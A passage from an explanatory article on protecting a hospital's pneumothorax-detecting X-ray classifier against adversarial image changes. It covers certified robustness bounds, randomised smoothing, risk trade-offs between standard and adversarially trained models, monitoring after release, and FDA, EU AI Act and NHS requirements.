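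Attack tests can only find failures. A certified bound is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit will alter the model's answer for a particular image. If attacks within that limit hide 25% of the pneumothoraces in a test, and proofs cover the correct alerts for 60%, the true sensitivity on that test under such attacks is between 0.60 and 0.75. For the remaining 15%, the attacks failed to hide the pneumothorax, but there was no proof that every other change within the limit would fail too.

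For the linear model, the proof takes one line. With 50,176 weights of size 0.01, a change of at most ε per pixel can lower the logit by at most

50,176 × 0.01 × ε = 501.76 · ε

The pneumonia image, which has a logit of 1.39, keeps its alert for any ε below 0.0028, or about 0.7 of a grey level. An image with a logit of 3 would keep its alert at 1.5 grey levels. Deep networks are too nonlinear for this simple calculation. Developers can compute limits on the change in the logit layer by layer, but in a large network these are often too loose to be useful.

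Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues developed in 2019, works with networks of any size. It adds random noise to many copies of the image and uses the model's most common answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the model gives that answer with a probability of at least p, no change with a total (L2) size below this radius can alter it:

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. This L2 radius limits the combined change to all the pixels, so a change spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image can be only about 0.66 of a grey level per pixel. The noise is much larger, with a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, and could easily hide the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung. In practice, the program estimates p from a sample of noisy copies,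 so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

A certificate can help with new patients as well as test images. If the model's answer for an incoming radiograph is certified up to ε, and an attacker changed the original by no more than ε, then the original would have received the same answer. The hospital could send uncertified images to a radiologist sooner, although a weak certification method might leave most images uncertified.

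The guarantee doesn't show that the answer is correct, because a model can be reliably wrong. It also doesn't cover a rotated, redrawn or swapped image. Hawkins and colleagues make this point about self-driving cars, where a proof that a network tolerates pixel changes below 0.06 reveals little about how well it will work in rain. For a radiograph, a more useful proof would cover a clinically meaningful change, such as the full range of exposures a machine can produce.

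### Remaining risk and the targeted patient

After adding these safeguards, the hospital still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and which model to use. The expected number of missed alerts depends on a, the share of pneumothorax images that an attacker alters before the model reads them:

standard model: 200 × [ 0.10 · (1 − a) + 0.60 · a ] = 20 + 100a

adversarially trained model: 200 × [ 0.13 · (1 − a) + 0.25 · a ] = 26 + 24a

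| Share of images attacked | Missed alerts, standard | Missed alerts, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0 | 26.0 |
| 1% | 21.0 | 26.2 |
| 5% | 25.0 | 27.2 |
| 7.9% | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| 20% | 40.0 | 30.8 |

The adversarially trained model misses fewer cases only when attackers alter more than about 7.9% of the images (6 divided by 76). There is no evidence that attacks on hospital images are nearly that common, so on this calculation the hospital should choose the standard model.

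But the calculation assumes that attackers pick patients at random. An attacker who wants to hide pneumothoraces has no reason to alter healthy patients' images, and can run the model first to find which images would trigger an alert. If every altered image belongs to a patient with a pneumothorax, altering 16 of the year's 10,000 radiographs is enough to pass the 7.9% threshold.

The average is even less helpful if someone wants to harm one particular patient. An attack on a single pneumothorax image raises the expected total to 20.5 missed alerts with the standard model and 26.1 with the adversarially trained one. But the targeted patient has a 60% chance of a missed alert with the standard model, compared with 25% with the adversarially trained model. By choosing the standard model, the hospital would accept a much greater risk to that patient in return for about six fewer missed alerts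 among everyone else.

Arithmetic can't determine whether that exchange is fair. Hawkins and colleagues suggest deriving acceptable levels of risk from existing systems, safety standards and the people who understand the setting. A hospital could set one limit for all patients and another for a patient whom someone deliberately targets. A hospital that treats politicians or prisoners might make the second limit stricter.

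A hospital may also be able to avoid choosing between the standard model and the adversarially trained one. If an integrity check stops nine in ten altered images and sends them to a radiologist, an attack rate of 10% becomes about 1% among the images the model reads, and the standard model again misses fewer cases than the adversarially trained one. The hospital could also run both models and raise an alert if either detects a pneumothorax. Without an attack, this combination misses at most 20 of the 200 cases. If 0.75 is the adversarially trained model's worst-case sensitivity, the combination misses at most 50 even when somebody attacks every image. However, it produces more false alerts, up to 980 a year instead of 490 if both models have a specificity of 0.95, and an attacker who wants false alerts has to fool only one of the two models.

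### Monitoring after release

Counting missed alerts would not reveal a small attack. The standard model should miss about 20 pneumothoraces a year, but that number would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4. An attack on 1% of the pneumothorax images would add an average of one miss a year. The yearly count would usually stand out only if attackers altered more than about 8% of those images, which is roughly where the choice between the two models changes.

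The hospital has to investigate individual missed cases. When a radiologist finds a pneumothorax that triggered no alert, the software should compare the pixels the model read with a fresh conversion of the archived file, and check the X-ray machine's signature. A mismatch would point to tampering or a technical fault. If the pixels match and the signature is valid, the miss is probably an ordinary mistake, which the developer can use to improve the model. This check works only if the server keeps a copy of the pixels the model read.

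Hawkins and colleagues also require monitoring the model's outputs and internal states, logging erroneous behaviour and planning how to respond to it. They also want the hospital to check the safety case's assumptions. If the safety case assumes that radiologists read every image within an hour, the hospital should measure the wait, because a staff shortage could make the tool unsafe even if the model hasn't changed. A new X-ray machine, a sudden rise in alerts or a run of failed signatures should trigger a review. If the tool becomes unreliable, staff can switch it off and return to the usual order, provided the hospital still has enough radiologists.

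AUC is a poor way to detect these problems because it needs confirmed diagnoses for both healthy and diseased patients, which arrive late, and it can stay high even when a change of machine moves every score below the threshold. Calibration, sensitivity in recent confirmed cases and the daily number of alerts are more useful.

Retraining the model can introduce new weaknesses, so each new version needs its own attack tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows manufacturers to submit a plan that describes certain future changes and how they will test them, and then make those changes without another application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers such plans for AI devices. A plan for this tool could include the attack tests that an updated model must pass before release.

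### What regulators ask for

The main US, EU and UK texts set no numerical threshold for adversarial robustness. They don't specify a perturbation budget, a required attack or a minimum sensitivity under attack, so the manufacturer has to propose and justify these.

In the United States, the general security guidance is FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued on 3 February 2026. It recommends a threat model, a security risk assessment and security testing, and it treats cybersecurity as part of device safety, partly because an attack can delay a diagnosis. These recommendations aren't binding, but section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets legal requirements for "cyber devices", which would probably include a networked classifier. Manufacturers of these devices must have plans for handling vulnerabilities, processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and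 a list of software components.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, addresses AI more directly. It lists AUC as one possible measure alongside sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, and recommends a confidence interval for every estimate. It also recommends reporting results at different operating points and for groups defined by features such as age, sex, race, disease severity, hospital and equipment. If a hospital can choose its own threshold, the tool should show users which one is active. These recommendations cover much of the evidence described above, but not sensitivity under attack.

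The draft's security section covers attacks on AI. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* lists data poisoning and model theft among these threats. The draft also includes evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input to deceive the model. The final version is on the FDA's B-list of lower-priority guidance and had apparently not appeared by early December 2026. But the law firm Hogan Lovells, in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, already reports a dramatic increase in reviewers' security questions specific to AI, even for products whose only connection is a USB port.

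The EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples by name in Article 15, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page gives in full. The article requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The system's instructions must also state its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually lead to a numerical standard.

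A pneumothorax tool would be high-risk if the EU's medical device rules require an outside body to assess it, as they do for most diagnostic software. Such devices were due to meet Article 15 from 2 August 2027, but in July 2026 the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) moved the date to 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. A device on the market before 2 August 2028 will have to comply only if its design changes significantly, but providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exception could affect many radiology tools if it covers public hospitals.

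The Act also requires a design that allows effective human oversight and helps users stay aware of automation bias (Article 14). The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life (Article 72). Both requirements are in the amended text set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

These duties could still change before they apply to medical devices. The amendment lets the Commission limit particular requirements where device law already gives equal protection. A separate proposal, described in the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), would more broadly limit how the AI Act applies to medical devices. Several governments support the idea, and some want powers to write AI requirements specific to the sector. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position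 in early 2027.

England has a requirement that comes closer to AMLAS. Two NHS clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it, each require a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply separately in Great Britain, and since June 2025 they have included stronger duties to monitor devices after release. As of 2025, neither the regulations nor the NHS standards set a minimum for adversarial robustness, but a manufacturer could record an altered radiograph as a hazard and include the attack tests in the safety case report.
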